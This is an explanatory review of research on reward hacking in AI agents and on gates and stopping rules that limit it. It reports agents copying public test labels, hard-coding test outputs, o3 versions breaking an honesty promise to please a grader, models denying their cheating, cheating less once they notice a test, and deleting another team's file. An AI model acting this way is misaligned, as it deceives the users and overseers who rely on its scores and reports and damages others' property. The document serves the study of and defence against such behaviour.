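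The stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The agent stops when the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the proxy's steepest possible gain. In the example the angle is about 37° and its sine is 0.6. The steepest gain is √5, or about 2.24, per unit of distance, so the agent should stop when the gain falls below 1.34. Along the wall the gain is only 0.71, so the agent stops when it reaches the wall and keeps a true reward of 13.3.

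The rule is cautious because it guards against every true reward within the angle θ. If the proxy in the example had been exactly right, stopping at the wall would have given up 3.3 of a possible 20 points, or 17%. Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated rewards. Optimising the proxy eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of the experiments, but because the rewards were random, this figure does not estimate how often real proxies fail. The rule prevented every decline in these experiments, but lost on average between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. It makes most sense when a decline would be very harmful, and it offers no guarantee if the true angle is larger than θ.

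Neth suggests a less demanding approach called "chill optimization", which means stopping when things start getting worse and looking for a better proxy. This doesn't require estimating an angle, only knowing whether true quality is going up or down. Even that can be hard to know, because harm may appear late or have some other cause.

Another common precaution is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping, ending the optimisation sooner without improving the gold reward at any given distance from the starting point. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

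### Why distance does not measure danger

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved a language model much further from its starting point than best-of-n did for the same improvement, but also much further before the gold reward declined. The method that moves a system furthest is therefore not necessarily the most dangerous, even though limits on distance suggest it is. They concluded that KL divergence, their measure of distance, is not a suitable way to compare different methods.

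Wahi compares three ways to optimise a language model system: training its weights, selecting among its answers, and revising its prompt. A small counterexample shows why they cannot be ranked by how far they move the system from its original behaviour. Suppose a system gives three worthless answers with equal probability, but the proxy awards 1 point to the second. Raising the first answer's probability to 70% and lowering the other two to 15% each produces a KL divergence of 0.280, yet reduces the undeserved average score from 0.33 to 0.15. Raising the second answer's probability to 40% produces a KL divergence of only 0.013, but increases that score from 0.33 to 0.40.

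Wahi then worked through a larger example with five possible answers and an initial true reward of 0.31. Proxy A overrates two answers that are rare and poor. Proxy B overrates the most common answer, which is worthless. Free adjustment of the answers' probabilities stands in for training, and a more restricted adjustment stands in for prompt revision. The true rewards, some of them calculated here from Wahi's formulas, are:

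| Method | Proxy A: peak | Proxy A: end | Proxy B: end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free adjustment (training) | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-n selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Restricted adjustment (prompts) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

The restricted method was by far the safest with proxy A, because it could not concentrate on the rare bad answers. The restriction gave no such protection with proxy B, where the error lay close to the starting point. The ranking of the methods can therefore change when only the location of the proxy's error changes. Real training and prompting are more complicated than these stand-ins, so the figures do not establish how the methods rank in practice.

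With proxy B, true reward also fell from the start under both training and selection. Wahi cites a 2025 analysis in which Khalaf and colleagues found that selection can make true reward rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or even fall and then recover. An agent that waits for a peak before stopping may therefore have done harm from its first step.

Limiting how far optimisation shifts the distribution of answers, measured by KL divergence, limits how much worse the proxy's error can become. If the gap between proxy and true reward varies by at most w across all answers, its average can change by at most w√(KL/2). With w = 1, this bound is 0.31 for the best of two answers and 0.78 for the best of eight, so it soon becomes too loose to be useful. Limiting the length of prompt edits doesn't give even this guarantee, because one added line can change every answer the system gives.

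## How often do AI agents game a score in experiments?

A proxy's error determines how much an agent could gain by gaming it, but not whether the agent will do so. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents game a score in a setting much like a keep-if-better loop. A user repeatedly asks a coding agent for a higher score, with little regard for how the agent gets it.

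### Thirty rounds of requests for a better score

In a small first test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each had to write a program that made yes-or-no predictions from census records. The agents received 600 training examples and 200 public test examples, all with the correct answers. The researchers kept another 200 examples private to measure the program's true quality. After each attempt, the user reported the program's accuracy on the public examples and asked for an improvement.

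GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each had five runs of up to ten rounds, and both exploited the public answers in every run. The public score reached 100% every time, while accuracy on the private examples averaged about 81%. GPT-5.4 first used the answers after 1.4 rounds on average, and Opus 4.6 after 3.6.

The main experiment had 34 tasks adapted from Kaggle contests, with tabular, text or image data. The agent started with a weak but working program and again had the answers to the public test set in its folder. It could read and edit files for up to 30 rounds. Thirteen models attempted each task three times, for a total of 1,326 runs.

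GPT-5 mini screened every round, and GPT-5.4 inspected the suspicious ones. A run counted as exploitative if the agent used the public answers as a shortcut in at least one round. This happened in 403 runs, or 30%, and at least once on every task. (The paper's conclusion gives 462, but its abstract and results give 403.) The rate varied enormously between models:

| Model | Share of runs that exploited the public answers |
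|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 91% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | about 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | about 15% |
| Five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 27% on average |
| DeepSeek R1 and three Llama models | about 4% on average |

We can work out approximate figures from the paper's averages for groups of models. The judge, GPT-5.4, probably missed some cases. On 214 rounds that people also labelled, it agreed with the human majority on 92%, missing 15 cases of exploitation and wrongly reporting two.

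The GPT models copied the public answers straight into their predictions in 94% of their exploitative rounds. The Claude models used the answers as extra training data in 71% of theirs. Training on the answers is less clearly wrong, because more labelled examples can make a model slightly better on new data. But it makes the public score useless as a check, and the user in this experiment had no other check.

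Better models exploited the answers more often. Across the 13 models, Chen, Lau and colleagues found a rank correlation between private score and exploitation rate of 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after 30. Much of this correlation could reflect differences between the four model families, since the Llama models rarely exploited anything. A weak agent may also fail to notice the answers or be unable to write the code to use them, so a low rate does not show that a model is honest.

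### Stronger pressure and an explicit ban

In the main experiment, the user was insistent. To test whether this mattered, the researchers varied the user's tone with four models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6) on three of the tasks. They ran each combination once, for 12 runs per tone.

| User's tone | Example | Runs that exploited the answers by round 5 | Average round of first exploitation | Rank on private data (1 is best) |
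|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | "Please try another clean improvement." | 3 of 12 | 19.7 | 0.92 |
| Medium | "Better, but keep going." | 7 of 12 | 8.2 | 0.44 |
| High | "This still is not enough!!!" | 9 of 12 | 4.1 | 0.33 |
| Hostile | Insults and swearing | 5 of 12 | 12.2 | 0.31 |

Polite requests delayed the exploitation by about 15 rounds compared with high pressure, and led to the best private results. If tone had no effect, a difference as large as 3 runs against 9 would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The evidence for an improvement under hostile pressure is weaker, because a difference as large as 5 against 9 would arise by chance about 21% of the time.

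Telling the agent not to use the answers had a larger effect. On the same three tasks, all 12 runs exploited the answers under the standard instructions. Nine still did when the instructions described the labels as part of a held-out test and meant for evaluation, not training or tuning. Only one did when the instructions included the sentence "Do not use public evaluation labels for training, tuning, calibration, or direct prediction."

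In one run with the milder wording, Opus 4.6 had to locate characters in images of old Japanese texts. It reread the instruction, decided that it should not train on the labels, and then copied them into its submission. Its public score was 1.00 and its private score was 0.01. The explicit ban worked better on Sonnet 4.6, which had to convert written Russian into its spoken form. Sonnet first proposed copying the answers, but dropped the idea after rereading the instruction, and scored 0.97 on both sets. Without the ban, it copied the answers and scored 1.00 in public but the same 0.97 in private.

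An explicit ban takes little effort to add and is clearly worth including, but it failed in one of 12 runs, so the true failure rate could be as high as 38%. The user also has to think of the exploit in advance.

### Passing every visible test

Removing the answers from the agent's folder would prevent this kind of copying. But a programmer usually needs to see some tests, and an agent can write code that works on those tests and little else. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far visible tests can mislead on 30 programming tasks. The tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format, at about 1,500 lines of code, to an operating system kernel, at about 110,000.

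The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, on average 59 per task, which check one feature at a time. A hidden set, on average 93 tests, checks the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test needs all three in one query. The hidden tests add no new requirements, and a reference program passes both sets. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as

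gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. For programs under 10,000 lines, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates was at most 21 points in bad cases. For those over 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program length. Length predicts the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21), because some short programs have difficult interactions between features and some long ones divide neatly into parts.

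One agent, asked to write a compiler, clearly gamed the score by writing a 2,900-line table that matched the test inputs and returned the stored results. Many other failures came from features that worked separately but did not share information properly.

The gap includes those ordinary failures, so it overstates deliberate gaming. Suppose an honest programmer gets every feature working, but each pair of features independently has a 90% chance of working together. A hidden test that combines three features involves three pairs, so it passes with probability 0.9³, or 73%. The programmer would have a 27-point gap without taking any shortcuts. The gap measures how much the visible score exaggerates the program's quality, whatever the cause.

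Better models had smaller gaps in SpecBench but exploited answers more often in the experiment with the insistent user. This may be because a better programmer is more likely to make the features work together, which reduces the gap, and is also more capable of using a file of answers. We can't tell from either result whether better models are more inclined to cheat when they have the same opportunity and ability.

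Zhao and colleagues also compared three ways of organising the search. One was modelled on Karpathy's autoresearch, which keeps the version with the best visible score, and it was not consistently worse than the others. With Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 points for all three methods. With Codex, the autoresearch method produced the largest gap, but with a third agent, OpenCode, it did better than a branching search. Running the search for longer did not reliably close the gap, and the largest gaps often grew.

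### A prompt and a model trained on the same flawed reward

A shortcut can be hard to find in thousands of lines of code. An optimiser that revises a prompt leaves a more readable record, because whatever it learns has to be written in the prompt. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) compares one such optimiser, GEPA, with reinforcement learning on the same flawed rewards. Both methods started from the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Reinforcement learning changed the model's weights, while GEPA changed only the prompt.

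In each round of GEPA, a more capable model reads the current instructions, a small batch of the answers they produced and the reward for each answer, then proposes a revision. GEPA keeps the revision as a candidate if it raises the average reward on that batch. When choosing what to revise next, GEPA considers any candidate with the best score on at least one validation task, so a low average doesn't rule out instructions that work well on a few tasks.

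The researchers built three tasks in which the reward was partly wrong:

| Task | What the proxy reward favours | What the true reward favours |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, half of them with a hint pointing to a wrong answer | The hinted answer where there is a hint, otherwise the correct one | The correct answer |
| Questions from users with delusional beliefs | Agreeing with users who trust AI, and sensible replies to sceptical users | Sensible replies to everyone |
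| Linking words through common phrases, then criticising the result | Answers that persuade an LLM judge, which is easier without self-criticism | Valid links and genuine self-criticism |

The multiple-choice task gives a model a strong incentive to game the score. Suppose the model knows the answer to 80% of the questions. If it ignores the hints, its true reward is 0.80 but its proxy reward is only about 0.43, because on half the questions the proxy rewards only the wrong answer that the hint suggests. If it follows the hints, its proxy reward rises to 0.90 and its true reward falls to 0.40.

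As this incentive would suggest, GEPA generally increased the proxy reward and the rate of gaming, while the true reward fell. For answers that gamed the reward, Biddulph and Carroll then used an LLM judge to check whether the exploit was clearly stated. The judge read the optimised instructions for GEPA and, for reinforcement learning, the reasoning that the model wrote before answering. Among models that gamed the reward often, the exploit appeared more consistently in GEPA's instructions than in the trained models' reasoning on all three tasks. The instructions tended to describe it in detail, while the trained models mentioned it in passing, if at all.

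The researchers then used a language model to delete the instructions that described the exploit. The proxy reward fell, the true reward rose and the model gamed the reward less often. The remaining instructions preserved legitimate improvements, which would be hard to separate from the exploit if both were learned in a model's weights.

This is a promising way to repair a gamed prompt, but the test made it fairly easy because the model was told which exploit to delete. Most of the GEPA runs also asked the optimiser to look for exploits, because the optimising models seemed to avoid suggesting them. We therefore can't use these runs to estimate how often a prompt optimiser games a reward unasked, although Wahi's optimiser did so when it filled a preamble with keywords the judge favoured.

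A readable prompt can also leave out bad behaviour that the model already has. In an early version of the word-linking task, the model rarely criticised itself whatever its instructions, so the optimiser had no reason to mention self-criticism. In a few cases, the instructions encouraged gaming indirectly, without stating the exploit. On two of the three tasks, no prompt fully matched the proxy reward from reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many answers from the model.

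### Does training make models follow the grader?

Reinforcement learning could teach a model one particular exploit or the general habit of working out what the grader rewards. The general habit would be more worrying because it would carry over to new tasks. It is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves exactly like one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

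In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) tested whether a model follows its grader by changing what it believes the grader wants. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing tasks at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. If each copy then behaves as the grader in its own documents would prefer, the model is following the grader. The researchers used training instead of the simpler method of stating the preferences in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve the prompt or suspect a test.

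They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run, without safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its work only by breaking the promise. They ran it about 300 times under each condition:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
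|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty had come to depend on what it believed the grader rewarded. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the earlier version did.

A similar trend appeared in 14 coding evaluations, where the documents described harmless preferences such as double quotation marks. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers. Their choices between users' and developers' preferences, with no grader involved, changed comparatively little. In a separate experiment, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 points, while a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86.

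We can't infer from these results how OpenAI's released o3 behaves, because the tested versions had no safety training. The trend varied between evaluations, and the tasks forced a conflict that may be rare in ordinary use. Within those limits, the results are good evidence that training changed what the model was following, because the two copies differed only in the documents they were trained on.

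Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, tracked this gaming from when it first appeared. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems and rewarded it for the share of tests its programs passed, using an incomplete set of tests. A program could fool these tests in three ways. For example, it could return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds. The model was given only the problem, not the tests or a list of their weaknesses. The researchers measured true quality with a complete set of tests.

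The share of proxy tests passed rose to 0.86. The share of complete tests passed peaked at 0.49 around step 100 of training, then fell to 0.12, while the rate of gaming rose to about 65%. Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation curves have the same shape, but here the researchers could identify the exploits responsible.

The model's written reasoning also changed. At step 40, it presented the object that equals anything as a real solution. By step 140, it wrote that the trick did not solve the problem but would pass the tests. To avoid relying on what the model happened to write, Beigi and colleagues also showed it a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether it would pass the tests, and how the tests could be exploited. The model improved first at judging correctness, then at predicting test results, and finally at describing exploits. All three abilities developed before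 gaming became common, and versions of the model that scored highly on these questions tended to game more later, even if they were not yet doing so.

Closing one loophole led the model to use those that remained. Rewarding it on the complete tests suppressed the gaming, but the gaming returned quickly when the researchers restored the flawed reward. Fixing a scorer may therefore leave a model still able to exploit the old version.

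*Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models from other developers on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring an answer from nearby files. The rate of gaming ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a DeepSeek model trained heavily with reinforcement learning. That model gamed the tasks substantially more often than a sibling, DeepSeek-V3. This fits the pattern from o3, although the two DeepSeek models may differ in many other ways.

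### The newest models

Developers now try to train this behaviour out. According to news reports in December 2026, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less than their rivals. The figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests that includes one for reward hacking. The test covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives more of the results:

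| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences at the top of the table are too small to rank the models. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between 4% and 50% is far too large to be noise. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public tests itself and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

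Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than metric gaming. It covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Some of the cheating in the table is therefore closer to carelessness with other people's property than to inflating a score.

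The trend across generations depends on the period and the test. The rate Gray Swan measured fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. In the experiment with the insistent user, the rate had risen from about 15% for GPT-5.2 to 97% for GPT-5.4. These tests have no tasks in common, so we can't tell whether GPT-6.2 would leave a file of public answers alone. As recently as July 2026, all five leading models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

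A low rate can also mean that the model has recognised that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to encourage shortcuts, and it took one in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% after peralice added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

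The post describes a few days' work, and peralice chose this environment and this line because they had seemed especially revealing. But the effect on Fable 5.2 is large, and it matters for anyone reading rankings of models. On a wider set of such environments, peralice found average cheating rates of about 10% for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5, two models that tied at 4.1% in Gray Swan's test. Fable 5.2 also exploited weaknesses in the scoring of an ordinary programming benchmark, where nobody had deliberately added an opportunity to cheat.

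### What a planted exploit can show

Researchers plant exploits because real ones are hard to find and hard to judge. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds known exploits to an established set of programming tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This avoids relying on human inspection or LLM judges, both of which make mistakes. Researchers can also test whether a warning in the prompt prevents exploits it does not mention, which they could not learn from the explicit ban on using public answers.

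Experiments with planted exploits are most informative when only one thing changes. The researchers kept the three tasks with the insistent user the same when they added a ban, so the fall from 12 exploitative runs to one is good evidence that the ban worked on those tasks. The comparison between the two copies of o3 is persuasive for the same reason.

They cannot tell us how often agents game scores in ordinary work, because the researcher decides how often an opportunity arises. We can write the rate as

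rate of gaming = share of tasks with an exploit × chance the agent finds it × chance the agent uses it

An experiment that puts answers in every folder gives the agent a chance to game every task. If only 5% of real tasks had such a file, an agent that exploited 30% of the files would game 1.5% of its tasks. Nobody has measured the share of real tasks that can be gamed, and it probably varies a great deal between carefully built scorers and hastily written ones.

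How easy the exploits are to find can also change the ranking of models. Suppose model A finds 90% of exploits and uses 10% of those it finds, while model B finds 10% and uses 80%. If every task has a hidden exploit, A games 9% of tasks and B games 8%. If the exploits are so obvious that both models find them all, A games 10% and B games 80%. A low rate in a test with obvious exploits is therefore evidence of how willing a model is to cheat, but little evidence of how many subtle exploits it will find in a long search.

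Automatic detection catches the exploits that researchers planted but misses any others that the agent finds, so an agent with a recorded rate of zero may still have gamed the score.

### User reports

Reports from users come from real work, but nobody controlled the conditions. Reward Hacking in the Wild, a project described in *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, has published 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving. It collected them from public posts, including complaints on the code-hosting site GitHub and discussions on Hacker News and LessWrong, and used a language model to sort them into categories. The project describes them as reports, not verified events.

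The classifier labelled 87 reports (2.4%) as metric spoofing, 217 as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. A report can have several labels, so between 217 and 349 reports, or 6% to 10% of the collection, have at least one of these three. Far more reports, 1,566, described agents doing more than the user asked, and 622 described destructive actions such as deleting files.

The 2.4% figure is a percentage of misbehaviour reports, so it does not measure how often agents game a score. To calculate that rate, the project would need to count every task that agents attempted, including those in which nothing went wrong, and it has no way to do this.

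The 87 reports don't show how many incidents occurred either, because an incident is reported only if someone notices the gaming and posts about it. If users notice half of all incidents and report a tenth of those, 87 reports correspond to 1,740 incidents. If they notice one in a hundred and report one in a thousand of those, 87 reports correspond to 8.7 million.

Metric gaming is probably underrepresented compared with other misbehaviour, because a gamed score looks like success, whereas users soon notice missing files. If agents gamed scores and destroyed files equally often, and users noticed 10% of the gaming and 70% of the destruction, the collection would contain seven times as many reports of destruction. This is close to the actual ratio of 622 to 87, although the true frequencies could be quite different. Changes in the number of reports over time are just as hard to interpret,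 because more people use agents each month and more of them know what reward hacking is.

The reports are still useful evidence of the forms gaming takes outside laboratories, and a developer can search them for exploits to test. To estimate a base rate, someone would have to draw a random sample of tasks from an agent's ordinary work and check the results without relying on the score.

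## Do pass-or-fail rules for each item prevent gaming?

Some scores let an agent make up for damage to one item with gains on others. A common remedy is to give each item its own pass-or-fail rule and reject any change that fails a required one, so that gains elsewhere cannot compensate for the failure.

This stops the agent from trading one item against another, but it does not make the checks themselves any harder to game. The protection also depends on how the loop combines the results. Suppose an agent is improving a billing program with six requirements, two of them essential, and proposes three edits:

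| | Now | Edit A | Edit B | Edit C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charges the right amount (essential) | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| Keeps card details private (essential) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Sorts invoices by date | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| Exports to a spreadsheet | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Prints in French | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Loads within a second | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
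| Number of passes | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| *Rule: more passes than now* | | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| *Rule: no new failures* | | Reject | Reject | Keep |
| *Rule: essentials pass, then more passes* | | Reject | Keep | Keep |

A count of passes is still an aggregate score, even though every check is pass-or-fail. Edit A has the highest count of the three edits, although it charges customers the wrong amount. Forbidding new failures blocks edit A, but it also blocks edit B, which loses date sorting and gains two other features. Checking the essentials first blocks only edit A. Requiring all six items to pass would reject every edit, including edit C, which breaks nothing.

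Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, recommend the essentials-first design for scoring records of an AI agent's reasoning. They would first apply pass-or-fail gates to faults that nothing should offset, such as premises without evidence, and then optimise a single score for everything else. They warn that an agent optimising the score alone could pad its reasoning with worthless alternatives to make up for overclaiming. They have not yet tested this design.

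### Small losses that add up

The gate in *SAGE* is a softer version of the rule against new failures. If w is the number of new passes and ℓ the number of new failures, the gate keeps an edit only if it meets three conditions:

- w − λℓ is above zero, where λ is the number of new passes needed to make up for one new failure
- chance alone would be unlikely to produce such a favourable balance of w over ℓ
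- ℓ is no more than a set share of the items that worked before.

The researchers compared this gate with a plain keep-if-better rule on five benchmarks and four language models, with the same optimiser proposing edits. In 19 of the 20 benchmark-model combinations, edits broke a smaller share of working items under the gate than under the plain rule, and in the other the shares were equal. The gate also produced the highest final score in all 20, so protecting working items did not lower overall performance.

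But the statistical condition can make a loop accept very few edits. At the usual 5% significance level, an edit that breaks nothing still needs five new passes to be accepted if λ = 1, and eight if λ = 2. An agent that repairs one item at a time would never get an edit accepted. The experimenters tuned these settings on separate data, and they suggest a looser gate where the checks are reliable.

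SAGE compares each edit only with the current version, so permitted losses can add up. Hamm and Zhang (2026) analyse this problem in *TAME* for loops that sort tasks into categories and let each category's score fall by a small tolerance at each edit. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points, and a system scores 80% on arithmetic and 20% on spelling. Each edit lowers arithmetic by 5 points and raises spelling by 7, so the average rises by 1 point and the edit passes. After ten such edits, the average has risen from 50% to 60% and spelling has risen to 90%, but arithmetic has fallen to 30%.

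The solution is to compare each category with a fixed level, which Hamm and Zhang call an anchor. If the anchor is the starting score, arithmetic can't fall below 75% however many edits the loop accepts. If the anchor is the best score so far, and arithmetic has reached 90%, the limit is 85%. These limits assume exact measurement. Hamm and Zhang prove that if the measurement error is at most ε, a category can fall by no more than the tolerance plus 2ε.

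In another experiment, a language model edited a prompt for reasoning puzzles in a loop. Without an anchor, the loop lost a category at some point in 13 of 30 runs while the average rose. The loss was never visible in the final prompt, so a check at the end would have missed it, but users would have encountered it in a live product. With either kind of anchor, the loop lost no category in 30 runs.

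By its formula, the formal guarantee requires about 1,200 fresh tasks in each of five categories for a single decision to keep ε to 5 points with 95% confidence. Comparing new versions with the best score so far also makes the rule too strict when samples are small, because that score is partly luck. If a category's true pass rate stayed at 80% over ten versions, each measured on 50 tasks, the best of the ten scores would on average be about 9 points too high. A tolerance of 5 points would then reject most new versions that were just as good as the earlier ones.

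### Rejecting harmless changes

Checks can fail by chance, for example because a language model's answers vary between runs. If 100 items each fail by chance 1% of the time, a harmless change passes all of them with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. A rule that every item must pass therefore rejects the change 63% of the time.

When a change must pass every check, adding checks causes more harmless changes to be rejected by chance. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a gate that rejects any change that breaks an earlier check. Its test set grew from 122 to 563 tests. If each test failed by chance 0.1% of the time, the gate would reject 11% of harmless changes with 122 tests and 43% with 563.

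A gate can rerun failed items or allow a few failures, but both remedies let some damage through. For 100 items with a 1% chance failure rate, the probabilities of rejection are:

| Rule | Harmless change | One item now fails half the time | One item now always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject after any failure | 63% | 82% | 100% |
| Rerun failed items once, reject if any fails again | 1% | 26% | 100% |
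| Reject if more than three items fail | 2% | 5% | 8% |

Rerunning failed items is better than allowing three failures, because it still catches every item that has stopped working. But it misses most partial damage, which only repeated runs of every item would reveal.

The agent must not be able to keep resubmitting a rejected edit until it passes by chance. With ten attempts, an edit that makes one item fail half the time would get past even the strictest rule in the table 87% of the time.

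### Choosing candidates case by case

Judging items separately can also help a search that keeps many candidates and has to choose which to build on. Genetic programming, for example, evolves programs by repeatedly altering and combining the better ones. A common way to choose them, tournament selection, draws a few programs at random and picks the one with the lowest average error. Lexicase selection instead goes through the test cases in random order, discarding every program that does worse on the current case than the best one remaining, until only one is left.

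The two methods can choose very differently. Here are the errors of three programs on four cases:

| Program | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

A tournament between all three always picks C, which solves no case exactly. Lexicase selection never picks C, because A or B is best on whichever case comes first. A and B solve all four cases between them, so combining them might produce a program that solves all of them.

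*Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) reports that lexicase selection outperformed tournaments on two standard collections of programming problems. But Geiger, Briesch and colleagues (2025) found in *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* that this advantage can disappear. They evolved formulas to fit numerical data, with 500 candidates, 2,000 generations and 30 runs per method. When they used all the training cases, tournaments still did significantly worse on two of the three main artificial problems and produced formulas up to four times as large.

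Tournaments performed about as well as lexicase selection, and ran considerably faster, once each generation used a random 10% of the training cases (7 of 70 on those problems). A likely reason is that an average over a few changing cases also favours different specialists at different times. An average can therefore preserve variety in a search, as selecting case by case does.

The prompt optimiser GEPA, which can revise any prompt that is best on at least one task, uses a similar idea. It first sets aside any prompt that another matches or beats on every task, and gives those that lead on more tasks a higher chance of selection. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, compared this rule with two others on four benchmarks, using the same small model:

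| Which prompt to revise next | Average score | Gain over the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, no revision | 48.84 | |
| One of the four with the best averages | 53.95 | 5.11 |
| The one with the best average | 54.89 | 6.05 |
| One that is best on at least one task | 61.28 | 12.44 |

An optimiser that always revised the prompt with the best average score tended to get stuck after an early success. On one benchmark, its final prompt scored 30.44, below the original prompt's 36.90.

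Neither method protects individual items in the final result. When its budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average. It would choose a prompt that passes nine tasks out of ten but fails the most important one over a prompt that passes eight, including that one. Geiger and colleagues also kept the formula with the lowest average error on the training cases. Selecting by task doesn't help with a flawed reward either, since GEPA still learned to game the rewards that Biddulph and Carroll deliberately made exploitable.

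### Gates in a working loop

Wahi added gates to the prompt-editing loops whose failures included the deleted rubric and the keyword preamble. The loop keeps a change to a prompt only if

mechanical checks pass, and an LLM reviewer approves, and new pass rate ≥ old pass rate

The mechanical checks are simple rules in code that limit the number of edits and added examples, search for instructions to open files or run commands, and confirm that the output format has not changed. The reviewer cannot overrule them. The final condition is still an aggregate, so a change that fixes three cases and breaks three others would satisfy it.

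In about 50 rounds of editing, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals:

| Reason | Number |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| Change told the agent to read files or run commands | 3 |
| Too many added examples | 2 |
| Rubric replaced with a placeholder | 1 |
| Agent passed a case that no honest analysis could pass | 1 |

The largest group of changes had passed the mechanical checks and received the reviewer's approval. Measuring the results showed that one of these changes cut the pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%, damage the reviewer had missed when reading the change.

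The total probably overstates how well the gates worked. It includes the deleted rubric, even though the gate had promoted it. Both rejections for too many examples also seem to have come from inconsistent rules, since the optimiser's instructions allowed three examples per round and the check allowed one. Wahi did not run the same loops without the gates, so we don't know how much the gates improved the final prompts.

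Wahi also tried to improve the judge that rated code quality. Over six rounds, the judge rated the same 54 directories, and Wahi compared its ratings with the reference ratings:

| Round | Change to the judge's instructions | Exact matches | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Lower maximum rating for memory leaks in server code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
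| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Lower maximum rating for a similar fault in user interfaces | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before the rating | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Rewording the rubric did not help, but asking for the rationale before the rating did. A language model writes its answer from start to finish, so a rating given first can't take account of the reasoning that follows. Wahi concludes that removing an option from a model works better than advising the model, which is also the argument for mechanical gates.

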